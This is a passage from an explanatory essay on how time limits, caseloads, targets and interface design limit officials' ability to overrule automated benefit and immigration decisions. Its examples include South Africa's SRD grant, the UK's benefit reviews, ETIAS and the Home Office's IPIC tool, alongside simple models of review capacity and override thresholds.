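Rule 204.00 is a mild example of the problem. It covers people who can still do heavy work and normally supports refusing their claims. By Talbert's account, the agency wanted to stop examiners from applying it by accident, so the block may have spared some claimants a mistaken refusal. But an agency could use the same method to block a rule that helps claimants, and the claimants would be unlikely to find out.

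He gives a harsher example from Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the US agency that detains people for immigration offences. The agency removed "release" from the recommendations its risk assessment software could make, and one study estimated that this halved the number of releases. Officials who had learned that a detainee was harmless could no longer get the software to recommend release.

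eCAT itself may be on its way out. Talbert described it as mandatory in May 2026, but by October the agency's manual referred to child disability claims "previously processed" in eCAT and named a newer system. The manual also requires a fresh look when a family asks the agency to reconsider a refused child claim. A different examiner and medical consultant must review all the evidence independently, including anything that arrived after the first decision. A parent who could not get a doctor's letter in time therefore has another chance to submit it.

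### A deposit that nobody could explain

The rules for South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant, one of the country's largest, gave refused applicants no such chance. The government introduced the grant in May 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic. It now pays R370 a month (about US$23) to about 8 million adults aged 18 to 59 who have almost no income.

*Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025), a High Court judgment of 23 January 2025, describes how applications worked. People applied online, and the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) checked their details against government databases, including those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid. It also checked with banks how much money had entered each applicant's account that month, and refused anyone with deposits above R624. If the databases and the bank check disagreed,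 SASSA followed the bank check.

The regulations reserved the grant for people "not in receipt of income or financial support". SASSA applied this condition to all money received, including money an applicant was holding for somebody else, although the regulations did not state that every deposit was income.

Two lawyers writing in the Daily Maverick imagine a woman whose relatives send money to her account for her aunt's funeral, which takes place a week later. When she applies for the grant, SASSA refuses because of the deposits, without asking what they were for. The lawyers are not neutral, since their centre represents an organisation that joined the case to explain the effects of automated grant systems. But the judge also described the bank check as making no allowance for the purpose of a deposit, for relatives who shared an account or for people who had no account.

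The online form asked how much money a person had received in the last month, including gifts, and Twala accepted that question as legitimate. However, an applicant could not upload anything beyond what the form required, so she could report the funeral money but not prove what it was.

She could appeal to an independent tribunal within 90 days, but the regulations barred her from submitting any evidence that she had not given SASSA with her application. The application form had no place for a funeral receipt, so she could not have submitted hers then either.

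According to Briefly News' *SASSA SRD Grant Declined?*, the tribunal looks at SASSA's records, the bank checks and the income databases, and takes 60 to 90 days. Because SASSA assesses people every month, an applicant has to lodge a separate appeal for each month it refuses. A tribunal member could spend a day on one of these appeals and still know only that R900 had arrived in the applicant's account. South Africa had added human review to an automated decision, but the reviewer had no way to assess each applicant's case independently.

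allAfrica's *SRD Grant Battle Reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026) reports that, according to the organisations that brought the case, the tribunal rejects 99% of appeals. As with a low override rate, most of the original decisions might have been right. But if only one appeal in ten came from somebody whom SASSA had wrongly refused, a tribunal that allowed 1% of appeals would have corrected at most a tenth of those errors. The rule against new evidence would have made even that difficult.

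Nobody has a firm count of the errors. The same organisations cited a 2021 estimate by a South African research unit that the system wrongly rejected 4.5 million of 13 million eligible claimants, or about 35%. The researchers based this partly on conversations with officials, who said that the unemployment data were one to two years old. Twala recorded the figure as part of the applicants' argument but did not adopt it as a finding, and the estimate predates the rules he was judging. He noted that both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable, which is firmer evidence than the estimate.

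Grant approvals fell from 10.9 million in March 2022 to 5.6 million in April, when new regulations took effect. Applications also fell, from 15.8 million to 8.1 million, and SASSA approved about 69% of them in both months. The drop in approvals therefore came mainly from fewer people applying, and it does not show that the bank check refused a larger share of applicants. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) attributes the drop in recipients to the new digital application process, but the regulations had also cut the income threshold from R595 to R350, which may have put some people off. The government later raised the threshold to R624.

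Twala ruled that income means money a person regularly receives from work or investments. Financial support counts only if the person has a right to it, which excludes occasional gifts. He found that the automated bank check was unfair and unreasonable, and that it violated the constitutional rights to equality and social security. He concluded that the government had kept the check in place to reduce the number of recipients. He called it absurd to make applicants responsible for updating records in the government's own databases.

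The government had conceded that its appeal process was too narrow, and its lawyers argued that a wider one would correct mistaken refusals. Twala agreed that it should be wider but thought that the delay would still harm applicants. Someone who needs R370 for food this month gains little from winning an appeal three months later. The ruling requires the tribunal to accept new evidence, according to *breaking barriers high court declares srd grant rules unconstitutional* (2025), a summary by the law firm Fasken.

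The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. The judges questioned whether the online system unfairly excluded people without telephones or internet access (Damons, 2026, *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*). They reserved judgment. Three months later the government was still waiting for the ruling and could not complete its plans for a permanent income grant (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*).

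### The case for using the data already held

South Africa's government defended the bank check mainly on grounds of scale. Its lawyers told the High Court that no other method could prove a person's income as reliably, and that a grant this large needed protection against fraud and mistaken payments. Twala agreed that safeguards were necessary but did not accept that these were fair. The government's argument has some force. SASSA assesses millions of people every month, and spending five minutes on each of 8 million cases would take about 670,000 working hours. A slow check can also harm honest applicants, who go without money while an official waits for a letter.

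The Treasury also told the court that excluding loans and gifts from income could cost up to R60 billion a year. The judgment gives this figure in one place as the increase in spending and in another as the new total. It makes more sense as a total, because R60 billion would pay R370 a month to about 13.5 million people for a year. Adding that many to the 8 million who receive the grant would give 21.5 million, more than the 18.3 million the government believed to be eligible. Twala considered the range of cost estimates highly speculative. On appeal, the Treasury estimated a cost of up to R139 billion a year, but that was for the whole High Court order, which also required the government to increase the grant and raise the income threshold.

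Whether a deposit is income does not depend on what the grant costs. If the country cannot afford the grant for everyone who qualifies, the government could change who qualifies and defend that choice openly. Refusing people because of money deposited for a funeral also saves public funds, but it excludes them based on how relatives happened to pay for a burial.

Equal treatment is a better argument for relying on data the system already holds. Every applicant with R700 in deposits gets the same answer, however articulate she is and whether or not the official likes her. When officials rely on interviews and visits, some of them will apply standards like the old Dutch rule about girls who could sew. But the same test can produce more errors for some groups than for others. Deposits are easy to interpret when a person has her own account and a single employer, but not when she lives on small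 loans, shares an account with her sister and looks after money for a savings club. People in the second situation are also more likely to be poor.

Finally, relying on data an agency already holds can protect privacy. If the agency has a reliable wage record, an official does not need to call an employer, question relatives or inspect someone's home. This argument was weak in South Africa, because SASSA was already checking deposits into the applicant's bank account, and asking her what the money was for would have intruded very little more.

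## The time a real review takes and the time officials have

An official who calls an employer, writes to a relative and reads the replies can easily spend an hour and a half on one case. Whether she has time for this depends mainly on how many other cases she has.

Let *M* be the minutes she has for casework in a day and *n* the number of outputs she receives. She needs *r* minutes to glance at an output and confirm it, and *F* minutes to assess a case fully. If she fully assesses *x* cases and glances at the rest, her time has to cover both:

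*x·F* + (*n* − *x*)·*r* ≤ *M*

Rearranging this gives the largest number of cases she can fully assess:

*x* ≤ (*M* − *n·r*)/(*F* − *r*)

In a hypothetical case, an official has 420 minutes to review 60 outputs. A glance takes three minutes and a full assessment takes 90. Glancing at all 60 takes 180 minutes and leaves 240. Each full assessment takes 87 minutes more than a glance, so she can finish two (240/87 is 2.76). If she overrules an output only after a full assessment, she can overrule at most two of the 60, or about 3%, however sceptical she is. Carrying unfinished files over to the next day would raise the limit to 4.6%.

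| Outputs a day | Minutes left after a glance at each | Full assessments she can finish | Share of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 390 | 4 | 40% |
| 20 | 360 | 4 | 20% |
| 30 | 330 | 3 | 10% |
| 60 | 240 | 2 | 3% |
| 100 | 120 | 1 | 1% |
| 140 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The limit does not apply to errors that are obvious at a glance, such as a birth date in the wrong century. For other errors, the number she finds depends heavily on which two cases she picks each day. If 10% of the outputs are wrong, she receives 30 errors in a five-day week. If she picked cases at random, she would find one of them on average. If she could see at a glance exactly which outputs were wrong, she would correct ten. But she may learn very little from glancing at a file that repeats the software's own data.

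Ninety minutes of work can stretch over weeks when an official has to wait for replies. If she starts two full assessments a day and waits three weeks for replies on each, she has about 30 files open at any time. By the time a letter arrives, she will have forgotten some of the details and must read the file again.

### Most of a working day for each claim

The UK publishes enough figures about Targeted Case Review, a large checking programme, to estimate how much staff time a full assessment takes in practice. Staff go through existing claims for Universal Credit, the country's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes, to find fraud and mistakes. They have to establish the facts about one person much as a reviewer of an algorithm's decision would, although they are checking claims rather than an algorithm's outputs.

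The Department for Work and Pensions' *Targeted Case Review Management Information* records 1,149,940 completed reviews. Staff found something incorrect in 243,600 (21%) of them. About 920,000 of the reviews took place in the financial year 2024–25, when staff found 187,800 incorrect claims.

According to the Department for Work and Pensions' *DWP blocks 1 billion in incorrect payments* (2025), the department added 2,500 people between July 2024 and February 2025 to reach its target of 5,930, which suggests that it started with about 3,400. If the workforce was between those two sizes and each person worked 220 days that year, each completed 0.7 to 1.2 reviews per working day. A review therefore took about six to ten hours of paid staff time.

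This rough estimate includes training, supervision, time spent chasing claimants and the slower work of new recruits. A reviewer also checks the whole claim, so an official resolving a single flag should usually need less time. But 90 minutes now looks optimistic for a case that requires outside evidence. If each assessment took a full working day, the official with 60 outputs a day could fully assess just under three of the 300 she receives in a week, and time alone would limit her override rate to about 1%.

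In 2024–25, staff completed about five reviews for each incorrect claim they found. At six to ten hours a review, that is four to seven working days per error. The share of reviews that found an error had fallen from 32% in the programme's first year to 24% and then 20%. *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, says 20% was below what the department expected. When a programme grows this fast, reviewers probably run out of the most suspicious claims and move on to ordinary ones.

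Even so, the checks appear to save more than they cost. The National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* estimates the savings at £581 million by March 2025, or about £505 per review. Beyond the Vote (2026), summarising a parliamentary committee's report, puts planned spending at £300–400 million a year, which is £300 to £400 per review if staff complete a million a year.

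The department claims higher savings. It announced £1 billion in May 2025, only two months after the date of the auditors' figure, so it may have counted savings more broadly. A spokesperson later put the total at £1.7 billion. The department now expects £13.6 billion by March 2030. Its original target was £2 billion by 2026–27.

Because staff time is expensive, the department has a reason to let software choose which claims to review. In 2026 it confirmed that it was testing a machine learning model to do this, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. Its permanent secretary, Sarah Healey, said the model would help officials prioritise cases, and the department promised that staff would always make the decisions. A model that raised the share of incorrect claims among those reviewed from 20% to 40% would halve the staff time spent per error found and put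 fewer people with correct claims through a review.

The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, is worried about whom the model will select. It said the department's earlier tools had disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and people from outside the UK. Staff decisions cannot fully correct that kind of bias, because even if a reviewer clears every disabled claimant the model wrongly selected, those claimants will still have had to find documents and answer questions.

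The department also says that some of the model's criteria must stay confidential to protect the benefit system. If reviewers cannot see them either, they will have to check the whole claim for problems. A reviewer who knew that the model had picked a claim because of a change of address could start with the address.

### Spending the savings

Agencies often buy a system to save staff time. Fully assessing all 60 outputs in the illustration would take 5,400 minutes a day, the work of 13 officials. An agency that bought the software so that one official could do that work has saved 12 salaries, but to assess every case fully, it would have to hire 12 people again while still paying for the software.

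Another of the department's models identifies child maintenance payments that are at risk of breaking down, so that caseworkers can step in early. The UK National Audit Office's *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers* reports the department's estimate that the project saved staff time equal to 49 full-time employees and kept 715 more cases a month out of arrears. Forty-nine people could carry out about 230 assessments of 90 minutes each day, so requiring staff to assess more flags than that would cancel the saving. Such a requirement would be hard to justify for this model, since a wrong flag may lead to little more than an unnecessary phone call, but easier to justify when a flag can stop someone's benefit.

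Automation can also give officials more time for difficult cases. When software decided 77% of Dutch child benefit applications, it left 23% for civil servants. If the agency had kept all its staff, and the remaining cases had been no harder than the rest, officials could have spent more than four times as long on each. An agency that cuts its staff by 77% gives the remaining cases no extra time, although they are likely to be the hardest.

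Whether an agency pays for review also depends on who gains from it. A reviewer who finds an overpayment saves public money, and the department can report the amount. A reviewer who finds that a debt notice was wrong reduces what the agency can collect, so her work looks like a cost in its accounts, even though the agency had no right to the money.

The same UK department has had to do this less profitable kind of checking for recipients of Carer's Allowance, a benefit for people who look after someone with a disability. Because its guidance was flawed, it incorrectly recorded 26,000 carers as having been overpaid and pursued some of them for debts. *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers*, a release from Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which examines public spending, says that staff will have to review 200,000 cases to identify everyone affected, which will take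 around two years. The committee also criticised the department for studying why claimants make errors more than why its own officials do.

In October 2026 the Department for Work and Pensions began requiring banks to identify accounts whose holders may have undeclared savings or have stayed abroad too long, which will create another large source of flags. The department's *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive* states that a flag does not indicate wrongdoing and that officials may need to make further enquiries. The government plans to place 2,000 more anti-fraud specialists in job centres. Whether the department has enough people to make those enquiries properly will depend on how many accounts the banks flag.

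### Targets and backlogs

When a manager measures staff by the number of cases they close, a full assessment looks like poor performance. In the illustration, an official who fully assesses one case spends an extra 87 minutes on it, enough time to glance at 29 others. If her target is 60 cases a day, she has an average of seven minutes for each, and one full assessment reduces that to about five and a half minutes for each of the other 59.

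The EDPS attributes the poor checking of debt notices in Australia's Robodebt scheme partly to internal policies and targets that put the number of notices ahead of their accuracy. On this account, officials had the power in theory to overrule the system and understood it well enough to do so, and more training in how the software worked would have done little to help them.

A backlog has a similar effect even if nobody sets a target. An official who fully assesses every case can complete 4.67 a day on average. If she receives five, she falls behind by only a third of a case each day, but after 220 working days she has 73 unfinished files and a new applicant waits more than three weeks. Unless the agency hires someone or reduces the number of cases, for example by capping caseloads, she can catch up only by doing less on some files.

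Managers have a reason to set targets, since an agency without them may leave people waiting for months. But when the target is a number of closed cases, an official gets as much credit for a three-minute glance as for a careful assessment, and can close many more cases by glancing.

### Ninety-six hours

The law may also set a deadline. The EU plans to require visitors who do not need a visa, including those from the UK and the United States, to obtain an authorisation before they travel. The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) will process their applications, but it is not operating yet. In August it was taking no applications, according to its official website (Donmez, 2026, *EU again pushes back ETIAS travel authorization scheme, with launch date uncertain*). The EU had still not named a start date by 19 October, according to a Ukrainian news report (UNIAN, 2026,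 *ЄС досі не визначився з датою запуску системи платного в'їзду ETIAS*).

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1240 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) already sets deadlines for decisions on travel authorisation. Software will check each application against databases and risk indicators. If it reports a possible match, staff in one country's national unit must process the application by hand. They normally have 96 hours to decide, counted from when the traveller submits a valid application.

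Those hours include nights and weekends. If a traveller applies on a Friday evening and the unit keeps office hours, its staff have only Monday and Tuesday. If another country supplied the data behind the hit, that country has 60 hours to give an opinion. If it replies at the last moment, the unit has at most 36 hours left. If it misses the deadline, the regulation treats this as a positive opinion, which favours the traveller.

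The unit can get more time by asking the traveller for information. She has 10 days to send it, and the unit must decide within 96 hours of receiving it. If serious doubts remain, the unit may in exceptional circumstances invite her to an interview, and it must decide within 48 hours afterwards. These extensions make a proper assessment possible, but a traveller due to fly next week may miss her flight. Officials must also choose their request from a fixed list, which may not include the question they want to ask.

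The regulation forbids the unit to decide automatically on the basis of a hit from the risk indicators, even when time is short, and requires an individual assessment in all cases. Officials must record their reasons whether they issue or refuse the authorisation, so they have to write them even when they agree with the software. Four days may be plenty for a unit with twenty staff that receives ten hits a day, but if it receives a thousand, its staff may be unable to both meet the deadline and assess each person individually.

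### Deciding in a hurry

Having too little time may also make an official think less clearly about the cases she does examine. The EDPS cites a 2017 paper by Cummings, mainly about aviation, which argues that automation bias can become worse when decisions are urgent.

A pilot may have only seconds to react, but a benefit officer who is short of time can usually put a file aside until the next day. The effect could therefore be much weaker in a benefits office, or it could take a different form, such as a habit, formed over months, of approving the system's outputs.

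More recent experiments support the idea of such a habit. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports from his own research that AI systems designed for immediate efficiency, especially those that gave direct answers, were associated with greater reliance over time. When the system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were worse at detecting even obvious errors. An agency could therefore see its staff work faster in the first months and notice only later that they were catching fewer mistakes.

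Spatola's article is an opinion piece and gives no effect sizes, so an agency cannot use it to estimate how many errors its staff would miss. The finding also concerns the kind of help people received, not how much time they had. He argues that productivity targets and a lack of time push officials to accept the system's output routinely in the same way, which is plausible but goes beyond the experiments he describes.

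He also cites a Stanford University analysis which found that explanations reduce over-reliance only when people have a reason to scrutinise the output and checking the explanation is easier than doing the task unaided. A busy official may therefore leave a two-page explanation of a risk score unread.

If time pressure does strengthen automation bias, the caseload formula overestimates how many cases an official will properly review. It calculates how many cases an official has time to assess, but an official who has come to trust the software may not use all of that time.

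### Saving exceptions for later

An official who can make only a few exceptions may deliberately hold some back. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) model this choice mathematically in *Budgeting Discretion*. The official in their model faces a series of decisions and can depart from the standard rule in only a limited number of them. Each time, she sees how much an exception would improve the result (Δ) and decides whether to use one now or save it for a case where it might do more good.

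Let *V*(*τ*, *k*) be the best total result she can expect with *τ* decisions left and *k* exceptions in hand. She should make an exception only if

Δ ≥ *V*(*τ* − 1, *k*) − *V*(*τ* − 1, *k* − 1)

The right-hand side is what she would lose over the remaining decisions by having one exception fewer.

In an invented example, an official has two decisions left and can make only one more exception to the rule. An exception gains nothing in half of all cases, 2 in a quarter and 10 in a quarter. If she saves it for the last decision, she can expect to gain ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 10 = 3, so she should use it now for a gain of 10 but not for a gain of 2. Under the model's assumptions, she is right to follow the rule when the gain would be 2, even though she knows it gives a worse result in that case.

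This may be another reason a third of the Polish officials usually or always left profiles uncorrected when they thought them wrong. As far as the published accounts show, Poland set no fixed limit on corrections, but a counsellor may have felt that her manager would tolerate only a few.

If every gain in the example were 100 times larger, the threshold would rise from 3 to 300 and the official would make the same choices. Pokharel and colleagues prove that this holds for a broad class of distributions. A low override rate therefore does not show that little is at stake.

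How early an ideal official uses exceptions depends on how unevenly the gains are spread. She uses them early and routinely when most would help about equally, but waits if a few cases matter far more than the rest. In one set of calculations with two decisions and one exception, she used it on the first decision about 32% of the time when gains were fairly even, 20% when they were more uneven, and 0.6% when they were extremely uneven.

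In the model, the official can see the gain without any work. A real official may have to spend the 90 minutes to see it, and by then she has used the time she was trying to save. The model is more realistic for a caseworker who knows the family than for an official who has only a flag on a screen.

Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records from homeless services in St. Louis, USA, from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers placed each household either in an emergency shelter or in transitional housing, which was scarcer and offered more stability. Because the caseworkers had no algorithm to overrule, the researchers fitted a simple decision tree to their placements and counted any placement that differed from the tree's prediction as an exception.

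Caseworkers' exceptions to the tree's predictions varied with the supply of places in transitional housing. When about four more households than usual had left transitional housing in the previous week, the odds that a caseworker would send a household to a shelter against the tree's prediction were 19% lower. The odds that a caseworker would place a household in transitional housing when the tree had predicted a shelter were 10% higher, although that result was only marginally significant.

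The odds of an exception of either kind were also 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday. Caseworkers may have used up their exceptions early in the week, as the model predicts when gains are fairly even. But households that had waited all weekend may have been in worse shape, and the researchers treat the calendar pattern as purely descriptive. They are similarly cautious about the result on the supply of places, since any theory in which scarcity affects discretion would predict it. Some of the exceptions may just be cases that a simple decision tree predicted badly.

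Pokharel and colleagues suggest that software could help caseworkers by showing them when to save an exception for a later case. That makes sense for housing, where a place that one household takes is no longer available to another, but less sense for a benefit that everyone who qualifies is legally entitled to. The man whose aunt lent him $1,200 is entitled to his March payment even if the officer expects to find a worse error on Thursday.

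## What it costs an official to overrule the system

Even an official with the facts and the time to overrule an output may expect trouble for doing so. She may have to write more, persuade a supervisor, go through a quality check or explain unusual performance figures. If the case later goes wrong, people may blame her. Outsiders seldom see the screens and staff instructions that would show how heavy these burdens are. The UK Home Office is a partial exception, because the campaign group Privacy International obtained redacted user guides for one of the department's immigration tools after requesting documents for a year.

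The tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), applies fixed rules to the department's records and recommends which immigration action a caseworker should consider next for a particular person.

### Accept, reject or hold

The Home Office's *Identify & Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) Returns Preparation 2 Service Reference Manual* (2023) covers the version for staff who prepare returns, the department's term for deportations. A manager filters the recommendations, for example by nationality, age or location, and assigns them to a group of caseworkers, who receive them in order of priority.

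A caseworker opens a recommendation and reads the person's details in IPIC. Before deciding, she must also check Atlas, one of the department's case management systems. But IPIC's reports include names, dates of birth and nationalities from Atlas, so a mistake in those details will probably appear in both systems.

To accept the recommendation, she clicks "Accept" and then "Submit", which confirms that she has recorded any updates in the case system. To reject it, she clicks "Reject", ticks at least one reason on a list, writes an explanation and clicks "Confirm". She can also put the recommendation on hold for a short time.

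| | Accept | Reject | Place on hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason from a list | No | Yes | Yes |
| Written explanation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Time in which staff can change the decision | 5 days | 20 days | No limit |

The Home Office reasonably wants the explanations because they help it find faults in the rules and the data. If forty caseworkers reject recommendations because the same field is out of date, the department can correct the field. But if caseworkers accept bad recommendations to avoid writing explanations, the department will not learn about the faults that caused them.

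### The complaint and the department's answer

Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* argues that this design pushes officials towards accepting the system's recommendations. Officials must explain a rejection but not an acceptance, and they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The group asks what would stop officials who face targets and backlogs from approving recommendations without thinking.

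On 18 August 2025 Privacy International complained to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. Its *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* covers IPIC and the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, which recommends whether someone on immigration bail should keep wearing a GPS ankle tag. According to Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement*, Privacy International claims in the complaint that "design nudges" encourage caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. The group wants the ICO to stop the Home Office from processing personal data with either tool.

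The ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024) records the position the Home Office had already taken on IPIC in a dispute over the documents. The department said that IPIC only makes recommendations. It said that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones and sets no targets for acceptances or rejections. Accepting a recommendation does not start the action, because staff still have to enter it in the main case system. The department also said that it does not use IPIC to decide who may enter or stay in the country, or who gets bail and on what conditions. Privacy International disputes part of this, because the training materials mention bail conditions and applications from EU citizens to stay in the UK.

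The ICO accepted the department's account and allowed it to keep its redactions. But it issued that notice nine months before the complaint, and it was deciding whether the Home Office could withhold parts of the documents, which did not require finding out how caseworkers behave. After the complaint, Computer Weekly reported that the ICO was investigating, but did not quote a statement from it. The ICO had given the Home Office a formal warning in response to an earlier complaint from the same group about GPS tags.

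The department's point about targets is relevant but narrow. Staff with no target for acceptances can still have one for the number of cases they handle, and the slower option then makes that target harder to meet. Privacy International describes the targets as punishing but gives no figures.

### How much work is a rejection?

If an explanation takes two minutes to type and a caseworker rejects four recommendations a day, she spends eight minutes a day on explanations, far less than the 90 minutes a full assessment might take.

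Accepting may even be slower, because the caseworker has to record the action in the case system and somebody then has to carry it out. The published version of the manual does not show how long this takes, partly because the Home Office redacted its example. Privacy International may be right that accepting is much less work, but we cannot tell from the screens alone.

The more important effect of the writing is probably that it gives other people something to criticise. Besides the user ID and date recorded for an acceptance, a rejection includes a paragraph of reasoning that a manager can read and find weak. The ministry could likewise read and criticise the Polish counsellors' written justifications.

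The rule on changing decisions is harder to interpret than Privacy International suggests. A caseworker has 20 days to correct a wrongly rejected recommendation in IPIC, but only five to correct one she wrongly accepted. Rejection should therefore be the safer choice for a caseworker worried about her own mistakes. But a manager also has four times as long to open and reverse a rejection as an acceptance. The shorter limit may also harm the person whose case it is. If a document arrives on the sixth day, the caseworker can no longer withdraw her acceptance in IPIC, although staff can presumably still stop the action in the main case system.

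### Who checks a disagreement

Some agencies may require a supervisor to approve an override. The published pages of the IPIC manual don't include this step, though the Home Office redacted almost all of a page that follows the instructions for rejecting a recommendation. Managers can open the list of rejected recommendations afterwards and change the decisions. A supervisor can discourage overrides even when officials don't need approval for them, as in the Polish job centres.

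If officials needed a supervisor's approval to overrule the system, they would have to wait for the supervisor and persuade her. If she has half an hour free at the end of the day, an official with four doubtful cases will probably bring the two that are easiest to argue. But approval could also make overruling less frightening, because a second person would share responsibility for the decision.

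Quality checks came up in a study of Avola, a tool that caseworkers in a Dutch city use to assess whether people qualify for welfare benefits. Avola applies the written rules of benefit law, and legal experts validate the coded version. The city lists it in a public register of algorithms, where it emphasises that the caseworker has the final say. For *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) held interviews and workshops with eight people to find out how much the register reveals. Four worked for the city, two for the municipal ombudsman and two for civil society organisations.

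One of the eight, a legal adviser at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, noted that the register could not show the conditions under which caseworkers decide. The adviser suspected that they might be short of time, and that a caseworker who disagreed with Avola might have to write a report justifying the disagreement, which quality assurance staff would then check. No caseworkers took part in the study, and the researchers did not measure how often caseworkers depart from Avola or what discourages them from doing so.

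If quality staff checked only the cases where a caseworker departed from the tool, they could give a very misleading picture of her errors. Imagine that she decides 1,000 cases, following the tool in 950 and departing from it in 50. She makes 95 errors when she follows it and 10 when she departs from it. The quality staff find only those 10, so every mistake the office knows about came from disagreeing with the tool. She would be sensible to disagree less, even though she was right in 40 of the 50 cases where she did.

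There is a case for looking at departures first, because a tool that applies the law in the same way to everybody protects people from an official's prejudices, and those prejudices could return when the official departs from it. If the quality staff have time for only 50 files, these 50 are a reasonable choice. The problem is the lack of a comparable figure for cases in which the caseworker agreed with the tool.

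In the Dutch city, even the tool's error rate is unknown. The city's assessment of Avola's effect on fundamental rights included a question about how it measured errors. According to de Troya and colleagues, the city answered that errors do happen but are too marginal to quantify. A caseworker who follows a wrong output may still hear about it, because the city passes complaints to the caseworker responsible for the case. But the researchers point out that if staff handle each complaint separately, nobody may notice that the same error keeps recurring.

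According to the ICO notice, the Home Office told the person who requested the documents in 2023 that it checks its rules once a year by drawing a random sample of data from a rule or feature. A random sample can include recommendations that caseworkers accepted, so it does not single out caseworkers who disagree. But the check is designed to test the rules, and may not reveal much about how carefully staff review the recommendations.

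### Names in the spreadsheet

The Home Office manual also describes IPIC's reports, which show how many recommendations staff accepted, rejected or put on hold, and whether each number is going up or down. Anyone who uses the tool in that part of the department can download a spreadsheet of individual cases that shows the date of each decision, the user ID of the person who made it and whether someone later changed it.

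A manager could therefore sort the spreadsheet by user and count each caseworker's rejections. There is no evidence that any manager does so, or that rejections affect anyone's appraisal or pay. A manager worried about rubber-stamping could also use the spreadsheet to see which caseworkers had accepted everything for six months.

Even without a target, a caseworker may not want to stand out. If she rejects 30% of recommendations and her colleagues reject 5%, her manager will probably ask why. She may be the only one who reads the files properly, but she, not her colleagues, will have to explain the difference.

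Of the consequences an official may face for overruling the system, blame has the least direct evidence. IPIC records the caseworker's name whether she accepts or rejects a recommendation. If an acceptance turns out to be wrong, she can say that she followed the procedure and the system's recommendation, whereas she can defend a mistaken rejection only with her own reasons. This could understandably worry her, but Privacy International's article does not describe the Home Office punishing any caseworker for a mistaken rejection. Caseworkers may also overestimate the risk, in which case a manager could reduce their fear by telling them what happens to people whose overrides turn out badly.

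### How sure an official has to be

A simple model combines these burdens. Let *p* be the official's estimate of the probability that the output is wrong. She values a right decision at *v*. She faces a penalty of *b_o* if she overrules an output that was right, and *b_f* if she follows one that was wrong. Overruling also takes more effort than following, and she counts that extra effort as a loss of *c*.

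If she overrules, she can expect

*p·v* − (1 − *p*)·*b_o* − *c*

and if she follows the output, she can expect

(1 − *p*)·*v* − *p·b_f*

The first is larger than the second only if

*p* > (*v* + *b_o* + *c*)/(2*v* + *b_o* + *b_f*)

The right-hand side is her threshold, meaning how certain she must be before overruling is worth it to her. The table sets *v* at 1. The other numbers are invented, and nobody has measured them for a real agency.

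| Penalty for a mistaken override (*b_o*) | Penalty for following a wrong output (*b_f*) | Extra effort (*c*) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 73% |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 75% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 82% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 56% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 100% (she never overrules) |

If there were no penalties and overruling took no extra effort, she would overrule whenever she thought the output was more likely wrong than right. At a threshold of 82%, she confirms outputs that she is 70% sure are wrong. In 100 such cases, if her estimates are accurate, about 70 people receive a wrong decision. She cares about getting the decisions right, since *v* is above zero, but not enough to outweigh the extra effort and possible penalties of overruling.

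The penalty for a mistaken override, *b_o*, cannot deter an official who is completely certain that the output is wrong, however large the penalty is. The effort of overriding, *c*, can deter her, because the formula reaches 100% as soon as *c* is as large as *v* + *b_f*, whatever the value of *b_o*. Blame therefore mainly discourages officials who have doubts, but a long enough form can discourage even an official who has proof. If a manager resents every override, including the correct ones, his resentment counts as part of *c*, because the official faces it even when she is right.

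An agency could also lower an official's threshold considerably by penalizing the two kinds of mistake equally. In the fifth row, the penalty for a mistaken override is as heavy as before, but the official faces the same penalty for either mistake, and her threshold is 56%.

A higher threshold also takes her more work to reach. If 10% of outputs are wrong, she should start by giving each one a 10% chance of error. To reach 50%, she needs evidence that is nine times as likely to turn up when the output is wrong as when it is right. To reach 82%, the evidence must be about 40 times as likely. In the earlier example of the man on SSI, his own account of the loan might be enough for the lower threshold, while the higher one might require his aunt's signed statement, which the officer would have to wait for.

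The model gives some support to having a supervisor approve overrides. If getting approval raises *c* from 0.5 to 0.75 but sharing the responsibility lowers *b_o* from 3 to 1, the threshold falls from 82% to 79%. The threshold would rise if the supervisor were slower, or took credit but not blame.

A recommendation can also change an official's decisions without telling her anything new. Before the agency bought the tool, she might have faced a penalty of 3 for a wrong decision in either direction, which gives a threshold of 50%. Now the penalty for wrongly following the tool is only 0.5, because she can point to the recommendation. Even if departing from it takes no extra effort, her threshold for doing so rises to 73%. The threshold would rise just as much if the software picked its recommendations at random, as long as her managers accepted them as an excuse.

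An agency could look for this effect if its software turns a score into a recommendation at a fixed cut-off. People just above and just below the cut-off have very similar scores and circumstances. If officials see the scores and still treat the two groups very differently, the recommendation must be influencing them.

Having an excuse can sometimes help an official. A judge may believe a defendant is safe to release but worry about the headlines if she is wrong, and a low risk score gives her some protection from blame. This may be one reason for the short-lived rise in releases in Kentucky, although either that protection then weakened or something else had caused the rise.

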